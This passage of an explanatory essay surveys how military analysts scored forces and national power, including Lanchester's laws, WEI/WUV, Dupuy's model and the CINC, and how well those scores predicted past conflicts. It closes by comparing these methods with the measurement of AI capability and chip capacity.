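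Testers can avoid choosing prices by publishing the whole curve, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. A reader who has the success rate and token use for each task at several budgets can calculate the cost-of-pass at today's prices and update it when prices change. If testers also publish the result of every run, the reader can estimate pass^k. McFadyen's and Rabanser's teams both used five runs per task, which is too few to measure pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts, directly.

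A published curve still depends on the harness, the feedback the model received and perhaps what the tester told the model about its budget. Curves also cost more to produce than single scores. A policymaker comparing twenty models may reasonably want one number, provided that the budget and success level are printed next to it.

Review time is harder to report as a figure others can use, because it depends on the reviewer as well as the model. GDPval's review time of 109 minutes came from experts grading unfamiliar work for the first time, and people who check the same kind of document every day may be much faster. A firm can take token use and success rates from somebody else's tests, but it needs to measure review time with its own staff.

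## How do military analysts turn counts of troops and weapons into fighting strength?

Military analysts have been adjusting raw counts for more than a century. Two armies of the same size can differ in weapons, training and position, and a government has to judge which is stronger before a war. Analysts usually give each soldier or weapon a value, add up the values and adjust the total for the circumstances of the battle.

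### Counting tanks and divisions

In the 1980s, the most important comparison in Europe was between NATO, the Western alliance, and the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union. *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988), a study for the US Congress, began with the Defense Department's totals.

| | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 230 | 121 | 1.9 |
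| Main battle tanks | 52,000 | 24,250 | 2.1 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 42,000 | 18,350 | 2.3 |
| Tactical aircraft | 6,550 | 5,125 | 1.3 |

These totals excluded France and Spain, although France could have contributed up to 15 divisions. Lussier included both countries, counted only active ground troops, and left out Pact forces that wouldn't go to the central front. By that count, NATO had slightly more soldiers, 2,385,000 to the Pact's 2,292,000. Divisions also varied in size and equipment. An American heavy division had over 16,000 soldiers and a Soviet tank division about 10,500. A tank division had roughly 300 tanks, while some airborne divisions had none.

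NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed even on the number of tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed both sides' counts from 1988 and 1989. NATO counted 51,500 Pact tanks and 16,424 of its own, a ratio of 3.1. The Soviet Union counted 59,470 Pact tanks and 30,690 NATO tanks, a ratio of 1.9. For artillery, the Pact-to-NATO ratio was 3.0 by NATO's count and 1.3 by the Soviet count. The two sides used different counting procedures, including for equipment in storage.

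Analysts called this sort of comparison a "bean count". In *Correlation of Forces*, a 1993 US Army monograph, Hogg points out that in a bean count, ten American M1A1 tanks equal ten T-34s, a Soviet design from the Second World War. According to the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1979), more than one intelligence director asked in exasperation, "What does it all add up to?" when faced with the official estimate of Warsaw Pact forces.

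The way analysts measure strength affects decisions, because planners compare force ratios with rules of thumb. Hogg lists the ratios that the Army thought necessary for at least an even chance of success: 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one, and 1 to 3 for a deliberate defence. Three infantry battalions attacking one armoured battalion meet the first ratio by number of battalions. But Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* explains that the armoured battalion has so much more firepower, protection and mobility that the attackers don't have a threefold advantage.

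### Lanchester's laws

Even when each side has only one type of soldier, an analyst needs to know how much better the smaller side's soldiers must be to make up for their lower numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two answers during the First World War.

Suppose Blue has B soldiers and Red has R. Each Blue soldier puts β Red soldiers out of action per hour, and each Red soldier puts ρ Blue soldiers out of action. The numbers then change at these rates:

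dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βB

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dB/dR = ρR/(βB), or βB dB = ρR dR. Integrating both sides gives:

βB² − ρR² = constant

If the constant is positive, Blue can eliminate Red and have soldiers left over, and if it is zero, the sides are evenly matched. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, so analysts call this the square law. Watkins reaches the same result by defining equal strength as equal proportional losses, so that ρR/B = βB/R.

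Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with. This requires soldiers who can see their targets and switch to a new one after each hit. If they know only the enemy's general location, they fire into an area, and their hits also depend on how many enemies are in it. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that continues the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, describes this as the case for the linear law:

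dB/dt = −ρRB

dR/dt = −βBR

Here β and ρ are both rates per soldier per target. Dividing one equation by the other gives dB/dR = ρ/β, so βB − ρR is constant, and a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its number of soldiers, not squared. Doubling a force doubles its fire, but it also doubles how many of its soldiers the enemy's fire will hit.

For 700 soldiers to match 1,000, each must be (1,000/700)², or about 2.04, times as effective as an opposing soldier under the square law, but only 1.43 times as effective under the linear law. If both sides are equally effective and fight to the end, the larger force finishes with √(1,000² − 700²), or 714, soldiers under the square law and 300 under the linear law. If the 700 arrive in two groups of 350, one after the other, the larger force finishes with 869 under the square law but still 300 under the linear law. Concentrating a force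 is therefore an advantage only when the square law applies.

Before using either law, an analyst has to decide how the two sides will find and fire at each other. A large battle also contains many smaller fights, which may not all follow the same law. Lawrence (2009) complains in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* that Lanchester supported his claims about modern warfare with an argument rather than data.

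### Weighted scores

Real armies combine rifles, tanks, artillery and helicopters. In the early 1970s, the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency developed WEI/WUV (weapon effectiveness indices/weighted unit values), a method for adding them together, according to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017).

The effectiveness index compares weapons of the same type. Analysts scored each weapon against a standard one, based on its firepower, mobility and ability to survive attack. For tanks, the standard was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00. The improved M60A3 scored 1.11 and the M1A1 1.34. The weighted unit value compares different types of weapon. The Army set it by pooling military experts' opinions on how much each type contributes to a unit's mission, in attack or defence.

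Lussier works through the score of an illustrative division with 150 M60A3 tanks, which have an index of 1.11, and 150 newer M1s, which have an index of 1.31. Together they count as 150 × 1.11 + 150 × 1.31, or 363, standard tanks. Multiplying by the tank weight of 94 gives 34,122 points.

| Type of weapon | Number × index | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
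| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defence weapons | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| **Total** | | | **122,305** |

A standard US armoured division scored 130,458, so this division equals 0.94 armoured division equivalents. The total hides some odd results. The division's rifles and machine guns add more to its score than its artillery does, because a weight of 4 adds up over thousands of them. Replacing all 300 tanks with M1A1s would raise the division only to 0.97.

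On the central front, Lussier counted 121 Pact divisions against 72 for NATO. Converted to armoured division equivalents, these came to about 75 and 49, which lowered the Pact's advantage from 1.7:1 to 1.5:1. A Soviet tank or motorised rifle division was worth 60–70% of an American armoured division. The conversion reduced some of NATO's forces even more, including those of France, which supplied about 20% of NATO's divisions but only 8% of its combat capability by this measure.

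Lussier's other assumptions affected the ratio far more than the scoring did. Lussier varied the delay before NATO mobilised, the allies on each side, and the time the least prepared Soviet divisions needed to get ready, from 25 to 90 days. Under the assumptions most favourable to NATO, the ratio never exceeded 1.3 in the first 90 days. Under the least favourable, it passed 3.7 on the second day and stayed above 1.7 throughout. Most experts' estimates of the highest ratio NATO could withstand across the whole front fell between 1.2 and 2.0, so analysts couldn't tell from the scores alone whether NATO was safe.

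They were more useful for comparing ways to spend money. Modernising American units would have cost up to $48 billion by 2008, and adding a division about $41 billion. Each would have lowered the Pact's advantage by only about 2%.

The method assumes that every additional weapon of one kind adds the same amount to the score. Under that assumption, the strongest division for a given budget would consist entirely of whichever weapon gave the most points per dollar. Lussier therefore recommends using the scores only to compare mixes of weapons that military experts already consider plausible. The method also omits training, leadership and supplies. Lussier asks whether an American reservist, who trained every year, was worth 2.0 Soviet reservists or 1.5, but the method includes no way to calculate this. Omitting supplies probably understated NATO's strength, since NATO spent more of its resources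 on support than the Pact did.

A weapon's fixed score also doesn't reflect the opponent it will face. Antitank weapons supply a fifth of the illustrative division's points. But in the 1980s the Soviet Union began fitting tanks with reactive armour, boxes that explode outwards when a missile strikes. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst, thought this could make 95% of NATO's infantry antitank missiles less effective. Their score in a fixed index would have stayed the same, because the missiles themselves hadn't changed. RAND's *Cutting Some Trees to See the Forest*, a theoretical study of Lanchester models, concludes that analysts should take the specific opponent into account when combining weapons into one measure.

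### Scores that change with the situation

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, tried to correct some of these faults with Situational Force Scoring. *Situational Force Scoring* (Allen, 1992) describes the method's four stages. The first adjusts the strength of each type of weapon for the terrain and the type of battle. The second adjusts the strength of the whole force for its mix of weapons, reducing it if the force lacks a type it needs. The third assesses the fighting, and the fourth distributes the casualties among the types of weapon.

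Two hypothetical forces each have a fixed score of 200. The first has 100 points of armour, 60 of infantry and 40 of artillery, and the second has only armour. With multipliers invented for this example, armour counts for 1.2 times its fixed score in open country and 0.5 times in a city, infantry for 0.6 and 1.5 times, and artillery for 1.0 and 0.8 times. A force without infantry then loses a further 10% of its adjusted score in open country and 30% in a city.

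| | Mixed force | Tank force |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 200 | 200 |
| Score in open country | 196 | 216 |
| Score in a city | 172 | 70 |

The tank force is slightly stronger in the open and much weaker in the city. A fixed score can't represent this, whatever weights the experts choose. Allen also describes optional calculations, such as one for a commander who holds back scarce weapons even though this makes the force less effective.

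The modeller still has to decide what a given ratio of scores means on the battlefield. RAND used a version of the "3:1 rule", under which attacker and defender lose the same fraction of their forces per day when the attacker has a 3:1 advantage, the terrain is mixed and the defender has prepared positions. This would make each unit of the defending force nine times as effective as a unit of the attacking force under the square law, and three times as effective under the linear law.

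The rule has several incompatible versions. Lawrence found that an attacker with a 3:1 advantage should suffer a third of the defender's casualties according to a 1958 Army manual, equal losses according to a 1967 rule for armour, and three times the defender's losses according to RAND. The political scientist John Mearsheimer and the analyst Joshua Epstein argued for years about whether the rule was useful for judging the balance in Europe, as the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts. Epstein preferred a model that simulated losses of forces and ground during a war, and Lussier used it as a second measure alongside the fixed scores.

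### Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, worked from the records of past battles. In the simplest form of his Quantified Judgment Model, combat power P is:

P = S × V × CEV

Trevor Dupuy's combat models calculate a force's fighting strength from the strength of its weapons (S), the effect of circumstances (V) and the quality of its troops, called the combat effectiveness value (CEV). The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018) separates the calculation into scoring the weapons, combining them into a force and adjusting for the situation.

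Dupuy scored a weapon's lethality by multiplying factors such as its rate of fire, range, accuracy, reliability and the number of people one shot can hit. He then divided by a factor for dispersion, because modern armies spread out and so give each weapon fewer targets. A machine gun that fires ten times as fast as an otherwise identical rifle gets ten times the score. The formula puts rifles and artillery on one scale without a vote by experts on their relative importance, which may be why Hogg recommended basing a standard Army method on Dupuy's scores. When combining the weapons' scores, the analyst adjusts for the environment, because bad weather and difficult terrain make some weapons lose more of their effectiveness than others.

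The factor V is the product of several multipliers, including posture (attack or type of defence), terrain and surprise. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy's surprise multiplier ranged from about 1.10 for a minor surprise to 2.24 for a complete one, and it faded over three days.

Analysts derive the combat effectiveness value from battle results. They score each side on whether it accomplished its mission, how much ground it gained or held, and its casualties. They then compare the ratio of the two scores with the ratio predicted from weapons and circumstances alone. If the prediction is an even fight but Blue scores 1.3 times as high as Red, Blue's combat effectiveness value is 1.3 relative to Red's.

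This is a sensible way to estimate troop quality, but the value also includes the effects of any mistakes elsewhere in the model. If Dupuy's terrain multiplier was too low, a side that often defended in hills would seem to have better soldiers than it did. The value can't help explain the battle it was calculated from, so an analyst has to test it on other battles. Scoring the results also takes judgement. An article from the Dupuy Institute discussing such calculations for Italy in 1943 expresses unease about the scores for mission accomplishment but offers no good replacement.

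This example uses illustrative multipliers, shown in parentheses. Red attacks with 200 points of weapons against Blue's 100. Blue defends from prepared positions (1.5) on difficult ground (1.3) with better troops (1.2), so its combat power is 100 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2, or 234. Red achieves some surprise (1.3), so its combat power is 200 × 1.3, or 260. Red's 2 to 1 advantage in weapons therefore becomes a 1.11 to 1 advantage in combat power. Once the surprise wears off, Red's combat power falls to 200, below Blue's 234.

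### How errors compound

Because the model multiplies its factors, their errors compound. Suppose each of the four multipliers in the example could be 10% too high or too low. If correcting all four favours Blue, the true ratio is 1.11/1.1⁴, or 0.76, and Blue is clearly stronger. If correcting them all favours Red, the ratio is 1.63.

Independent errors partly cancel out. Their logarithms add, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of multipliers. If four multipliers each have a typical error of 10%, the ratio has a typical error of about 21%. The chance that Red is really ahead is then only about 70%, even if the weapon scores are exactly right.

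| Multipliers, each with a 10% error | Combined factor if errors are independent | Combined factor if all errors point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 1.39 | 3.14 |

The true figure for a real model probably lies between the two columns. The same people often set several of the multipliers, and some multipliers overlap. For example, troops usually prepare their positions on ground that is easy to defend, so an analyst who credits them fully for both the positions and the ground may count part of the same advantage twice.

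A weighted sum is less sensitive to an error in one of its inputs. If the tank weight in WEI/WUV is 10% too high, the illustrative division's score rises by less than 3%, because tanks supply only 28% of its points. The error also inflates both sides' scores, so Lussier expected most of it to cancel out of the ratio. A mistake in the multiplier for prepared positions can't cancel, because only the defender gets that multiplier. The square law magnifies errors in headcounts, so overcounting soldiers by 10% overestimates strength by 21%.

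An analyst who adds a factor that matters could therefore end up with a less accurate ratio if nobody can measure that factor well. Many of the factors rested on weak evidence. *Models, Data, and War*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, distinguished quantitative work based on scientific fact from work based on "quantified judgment", and warned that the same techniques could be used for either. According to the Dupuy Institute, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal in 1991 called the lack of real-world data beneath combat models a "base of sand".

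Military planners kept using scores anyway because the alternative was to compare forces by raw counts or intuition. A RAND wargame discussed in the Dupuy Institute's *Are They Channeling Trevor Dupuy?* (2016) still scored units weapon by weapon and adjusted the scores for training.

### Measuring whole countries

For long wars and rivalries between states, political scientists use broader measures, because a country can turn people and industry into armies. The best known is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which J. David Singer created in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on conflicts. It is the mean of a country's shares of six world totals:

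CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel)/6

Producing a third of the world's iron and steel adds 0.056 to a country's score, which is more than Japan's entire score of 0.043 in 2007. Three of the six components count people, which favours populous countries even when they are poor. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, so by this measure China was already 40% more powerful.

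The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that such totals ignore costs. A large population produces a great deal, but it also consumes much of what it produces, and the government has to feed, police and administer it before it can use anything abroad. In 2018 he proposed multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per head:

power = GDP × GDP/population = GDP²/population

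A country with a billion people and a GDP of $10 trillion has twice the output of a country with 100 million people and a GDP of $5 trillion, but its GDP per head is only $10,000, compared with $50,000. By Beckley's measure, the smaller country is 2.5 times as powerful. If two identical countries merged, the new country would score twice as much as either did alone, because GDP per head wouldn't change. If one country doubled its GDP without gaining any people, its score would quadruple.

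At market exchange rates, US GDP in 2007 was about $14.5 trillion and China's was about $3.6 trillion. Beckley's formula then makes the United States roughly 70 times as powerful as China, in the same year that the CINC ranked China ahead. That figure is not a literal ratio of strength, and it depends heavily on how the analyst converts currencies. Adjusting for lower prices in China would multiply its GDP by about 2.5. Because the formula squares GDP, this would reduce the ratio by a factor of about six, to around 12.

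## Did adjusted measures of military strength predict who won?

In 2007, China ranked above the United States on the CINC but far below it on Beckley's formula. The two countries weren't at war, so there was no outcome to test those rankings against. Researchers can instead check how well each measure predicted the winners of many past disputes and battles.

### Predicting the outcomes of disputes

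The CINC is the most important measure to test because so many researchers use it. *The Balance of Power and War* remarks that it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use it. Researchers usually compare two countries by their capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both. For China against the United States in 2007, this ratio is 0.199/(0.199 + 0.142), or 0.58.

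In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested this ratio on about 1,700 militarised disputes since 1816, ranging from threats of force to wars. Most of these disputes ended in a stalemate rather than a win for either side, so a simple count of correct predictions is uninformative. If 80% of disputes are stalemates, a forecaster who always predicts a stalemate is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the countries.

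A better test uses the probability a model assigned to the actual outcome. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is that probability, so confident mistakes raise it the most. Suppose 80% of disputes end in stalemate, 12% in a win for the country that started them and 8% in a win for the other country. A model with no predictors assigns those three probabilities to every dispute and has a log loss of 0.635. A model with a log loss of 0.622 has reduced the loss by 2%.

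On the real disputes, Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio predicted outcomes barely better than random guessing. They then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. The DOE score uses each of the CINC's six components as a separate predictor instead of averaging them, so steel production can matter more in one period than in another, or matter only for a country that also has a large army.

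According to Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, the researchers filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which creates several complete copies with different plausible values for whatever is missing. They trained a collection of machine-learning models on these copies and combined the models' predictions. This produces three probabilities for any two countries in a given year, one for each outcome.

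A flexible model can fit the disputes it was trained on without learning anything that applies to others. Carroll and Kenkel therefore used cross-validation. They divided the disputes into groups, trained the model on all but one group, predicted the outcomes in the remaining group, and repeated the process for every group. The DOE score improved predictions by about ten times as much as the capability ratio did, but the ratio improved them very little. If the ratio had removed 2% of the prediction error, for example, the score would have removed 20% and left 80%.

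Using the new score also changed the results of other research. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 studies that had used the capability ratio to control for differences in power. Replacing the ratio with the DOE score usually improved the fit, both to the data used for fitting and to held-out data. They also repeated a 2008 study in which William Reed and colleagues examined how power and the benefits each state enjoys affect the risk of conflict. With the DOE score, the risk was always highest when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power, contrary to the original conclusions.

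These tests don't show that material strength is unimportant. Governments choose which disputes to enter, and a weak state often gives in to a much stronger one before a dispute begins. The disputes that occur therefore include fewer of the lopsided cases that a strength ratio would predict best. Cross-validation also mixes periods, so a model can learn from a dispute in 1970 before it predicts one in 1960, which a forecaster in 1960 couldn't have done.

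### When does a different formula help?

Adding variables to an index often changes very little. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) describes a RAND study for the US Army, which found that complex indices almost always ranked countries in the same order as a single variable such as GDP or military spending. Two other scholars who compared such indices complained of "needless additional data and arithmetic computation". If we predict that the stronger side will win, two indices with the same ranking predict the same winners, even if the gaps between countries' scores differ.

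Beckley's formula, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, changes the ranking of China and Britain in 1870. Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 international dollars, put China's GDP that year at about $190 billion and Britain's at $100 billion. GDP per head was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. China leads by 1.9 to 1 on GDP, but Britain leads by 3.2 to 1 on Beckley's formula. Britain had beaten China in two wars by then, so the second figure looks more sensible.

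*The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) compares net indicators, which allow for the cost of supporting a population, with gross indicators such as GDP and the CINC. The net indicators more accurately predicted the outcomes of disputes and wars involving great powers over 200 years. When Beckley re-ran recent studies from leading journals, net indicators also improved the fit in most of them. This second test measured fit on the same data used to estimate each study's model. That is less of a problem than it would be for a machine-learned score, because the formula has no weights to fit. But Beckley knew the history when he chose the formula, and historical GDP figures are rough. Using Maddison's estimates, Britain's net score only matches China's around 1850, several years after Britain won the First Opium War.

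Souva's *Material military power* (2023) counts weapons instead of steel and people. It scores countries from 1865 to 2019 on their major land, sea and air weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Souva finds that this measure predicts the outcomes of wars and accounts for military threats better than the alternatives. This is plausible, because steel production measures what a country might be able to build, which matters in a long war, but a war that lasts a few weeks depends on the weapons it already has.

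### The way forces fight

Even a large advantage in resources doesn't guarantee victory. The American Interest cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars between very unequal opponents over two centuries. The stronger side won about 70% of them, but fewer than half after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributed the results to strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies seeking battle, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When they fought in different ways, as when a regular army faced guerrillas, the weaker side won more than 60% of the time.

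Stephen Biddle makes a similar argument about conventional battles in *Military Power* (2004). He found that the standard measures of capability predicted victory little better than a coin toss, and proposed that force employment, the way armies use their troops and weapons, explained much of what those measures missed. He argues that since about 1917 armies have survived modern firepower through what he calls the modern system, in which they spread out, use cover, keep reserves, defend in depth, and coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery.

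Biddle chose battles in which numbers and technology should have led to a different result. In March 1918, Germany had only a modest overall advantage on the Western Front, where attackers had failed to break through for more than three years. German infantry moved in small groups behind a short, intense bombardment, while the British had crowded too many troops near the front. The Germans broke through and advanced up to 40 miles. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked with air supremacy and well over 1,000 tanks against a few hundred German ones. The German defence was deep, and the British tanks advanced close together with too little infantry. The British gained about seven miles, lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through.

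Biddle also used a simulation of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. When the simulated Iraqi troops avoided mistakes the real ones had made, such as leaving their tanks in poorly prepared positions, American losses rose sharply even though neither side's equipment had changed. The simulation is useful because a historian can't rerun a battle with only one thing changed, but its results are only as reliable as its combat model.

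This is strong evidence that force employment matters, but it doesn't give a planner a forecast. Biddle knew from the archives how the British had arranged their defences in 1918, whereas a planner has to judge before the battle how well an army will disperse or coordinate, and armies often do worse in combat than on exercises. Arreguín-Toft's explanation has the same problem, because a government may not know which strategy its opponent will choose.

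### Dupuy's circular values

Dupuy first developed his model on 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, and it reproduced their results well once he included combat effectiveness values, his multipliers for troop quality. But those values came from the same results, and critics objected that a model adjusted this way will fit any set of battles.

The table shows four invented battles between the same two armies. A ratio above 1 favours Blue, and a ratio below 1 favours Red. The implied quality is the actual result divided by the ratio without quality.

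| Battle | Ratio without quality | Actual result | Blue's implied quality | Prediction using the other three battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

If the analyst multiplies each ratio by the quality value from the same battle, the model matches all four results exactly. It would match any results, because the multiplication reverses the division.

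The last column gives a fairer test, in which the analyst predicts each battle using the geometric mean of the quality values from the other three. For battle 4, the mean is the cube root of 1.50 × 0.80 × 1.20, or 1.13, so the prediction is 0.95 × 1.13 = 1.07. That favours Blue, but Red won. The model gets all four battles wrong in this test. Without a quality value it would have got battle 4 right, so the adjustment made its record worse.

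Dupuy's defenders reply that real quality values aren't scattered like this. Dupuy estimated that German ground troops consistently inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than their British and American opponents, whether attacking or defending and whether they won or lost. His quality values for them were typically around 1.2. If the value is about the same in most battles, an analyst can estimate it from some of them and use it to predict others, which is a good answer to the charge that the values are arbitrary.

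In 1986 the historian John Sloan Brown argued in *Military Affairs* that Dupuy's sample gave too much weight to Germany's better divisions, which Dupuy disputed in the same journal. Steady values could also come from a steady error elsewhere in the model, such as underrating the advantage of defending, since the Germans were usually on the defensive in Italy. Testing the model on held-out Italian battles wouldn't reveal this error, because it would improve those predictions too. The held-out battles should come from another campaign, preferably one in which the Germans attacked more often, and the analyst should fix every multiplier before looking at the results.

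### The three-to-one dispute

Mearsheimer and Epstein disagreed about whether a simple ratio is better than a detailed model whose inputs nobody knows well. Mearsheimer argued in the 1980s that the Warsaw Pact was unlikely to win quickly in Europe. He reasoned that an attacker needs roughly a 3:1 advantage where it tries to break through, and that NATO could prevent the Pact from getting one in enough places.

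The overall ratio of forces doesn't determine the ratio in each sector. Suppose NATO spreads 80 brigades evenly across eight sectors, with ten in each, and the Pact has 120. The Pact's overall advantage is only 1.5 to 1, but it can put 30 brigades into each of three sectors, where it outnumbers NATO 3 to 1, and six into each of the other five. NATO outnumbers it 1.7 to 1 in those five, which by the same rule is too little for a counterattack. Mearsheimer's case therefore depended on how quickly NATO could move reserves and how many Pact troops could fit into a narrow sector.

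Epstein objected that attackers had often won with less than a 3:1 advantage, and that the rule ignored air power and a defender's ability to retreat. His Adaptive Dynamic Model calculates a war day by day. A defender withdraws faster when its losses exceed what it will accept, giving up ground to save troops, and an attacker slows down when its own losses are too high. The model's inputs are each side's tolerance for losses, the rate at which they destroy each other's forces, the attacker's initial pace, the defender's maximum rate of withdrawal, and the effects of aircraft.

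Mearsheimer replied that nobody could measure many of these inputs reliably. Small errors in a daily rate also compound. A force that loses 3% of its strength a day has 40% left after 30 days, while one that loses 4% has 29%. But the simple rule rests on unstated assumptions about the same things, and Epstein's model at least lets a reader change one and see how the result changes.

Epstein's historical examples refute the idea that 3:1 is a minimum. They are weaker evidence against the rule as an average, because commanders are more likely to attack with a small advantage when they have surprise or better troops. In *Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule* (1989), Dupuy argued that the ratio is meaningful only for combat power, after adjusting for weapons, terrain and troop quality. This adjustment makes the rule more accurate in principle, but it also makes the rule depend on the same disputed multipliers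 as Dupuy's own model.

### Forecasts made before the fighting

The Soviet Union never attacked, but Epstein and Mearsheimer both made public forecasts before the ground war against Iraq in 1991. Epstein's model predicted about 3,300 to 16,000 American casualties. Mearsheimer expected a quick victory with fewer than 1,000, because Iraq's army was badly prepared for mobile tank battles and American forces had better training, equipment and air support. About 150 Americans died in action and fewer than 500 were wounded, a total less than a fifth of Epstein's lowest figure. Dupuy also correctly predicted a quick victory, but he too overestimated casualties.

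This was a real test because none of the forecasters could adjust a forecast to fit the result. The result supports Mearsheimer's judgement more than the 3:1 rule, which he didn't need for this forecast. One unusually lopsided war can't show which method is better in general, but the large error in the model's casualty figures supports Biddle's point that an army's mistakes can matter as much as its equipment.

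Forecasts of the war in Ukraine erred in the other direction, with many experts expecting a rapid Russian victory. *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, compares expert assessments from before the 2022 invasion with what happened. It concludes that the experts overestimated Russia's forces, partly by paying too much attention to modern equipment, and underestimated Ukraine's. The study critiques written judgements and doesn't test force scores statistically, so it can't show how much any particular correction would have helped.

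In 2022 Russia failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within weeks. A rough calculation suggests that Beckley's formula wouldn't have predicted this. In 2021 Russia's GDP was about nine times Ukraine's, and its military spending was about eleven times Ukraine's. Since Russia also had the higher GDP per head, the formula raises its advantage to roughly 25 to 1. The formula improves predictions across two centuries of wars, but it can still make the forecast for a particular war worse.

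Ukraine also received weapons and money from much richer countries, which no measure of Ukraine's own resources includes. Adding the donors' full strength to Ukraine's would be just as misleading, because they committed only part of it. In a study summarised in *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay argue that a coalition's effective power isn't the sum of its members' capabilities, because each member may leave the effort to the others. Their model estimates effort from how disputes and wars turned out, so it too needs testing on conflicts it wasn't fitted to.

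## Does military force scoring carry over to AI?

A coalition's total strength doesn't show how much of it the members will commit, just as a count of AI chips or agents doesn't show how many will be used. The record of combat models suggests which mistakes to look for in AI measures, but the comparison is an analogy, so that record isn't evidence about AI.

### What the two problems share

Military and AI analysts both start from things they can count, such as tanks or chips, and find quality much harder to observe. Dupuy worked out troop quality from the part of a battle's result that weapons and circumstances didn't explain. Researchers similarly estimate algorithmic efficiency from the part of a model's performance that its training compute doesn't explain. Both estimates therefore include any errors made elsewhere in the calculation.

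Conditions also matter in both fields. The harness a model runs in can change its score as much as terrain changes the strength of a tank force.

### Where the analogy breaks down

AI testers can easily repeat their experiments. Carroll and Kenkel had about 1,700 disputes from two centuries to work with, while a tester can get the same number of results by running 340 tasks five times each. The tester can also change the harness and keep everything else the same. Biddle could do this for a battle only in a simulation. AI researchers therefore have less excuse for setting weights by a vote of experts, as the US Army did for its weapons.

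Developers can also copy a model exactly. Two divisions with the same equipment may differ in training and morale, but a measurement of one copy of a model applies to every copy run under the same conditions. But the copies also share the same weaknesses. If ten soldiers each independently miss a target 10% of the time, the chance that all ten miss is one in ten billion. If a model hasn't learned a fact, ten copies of it will probably all get a question about that fact wrong.

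Many AI tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no opponent, so Lanchester's laws, which describe two sides destroying each other, don't apply to them. Cybersecurity is an exception. A model's score for breaking into computers can go out of date when defenders repair the faults the model exploits, much as reactive armour reduced the value of antitank missiles.

The last difference is that AI developers can study public benchmarks and train their models on similar tasks, whereas an army training for a war can't see the battle in advance. This makes AI measures less reliable than force scores. A formula that predicted real performance well last year may predict it badly this year.

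### A force score for chips

Epoch AI publishes an index for AI chips that closely resembles the Army's index of weapon effectiveness. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold by this measure, while the raw count of 8-bit operations per second grew only 2.6-fold.

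The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains the calculation, which covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Each request in the assumed workload has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. Chips therefore score higher for large, fast memory and quick connections to other chips, as well as for arithmetic. One Nvidia GB300 counts as eight of the older H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in raw operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supply about 73% of the adjusted capacity but only 50% of the raw compute.

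Unlike a tank's score, a chip's score is easy to check. When Epoch AI compared the index with the GB300's performance on the model Kimi K3, the chip handled about half the estimated work. If every chip falls short by half, the estimate of total capacity is twice what it should be, but growth is still 4.6-fold. If only the Blackwell chips fall short, growth could be as low as 2.9-fold, not far above the raw figure. Testing one model on one chip isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

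A more direct method is to count how many agents a system can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting its speed targets. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt.

### Counting agents

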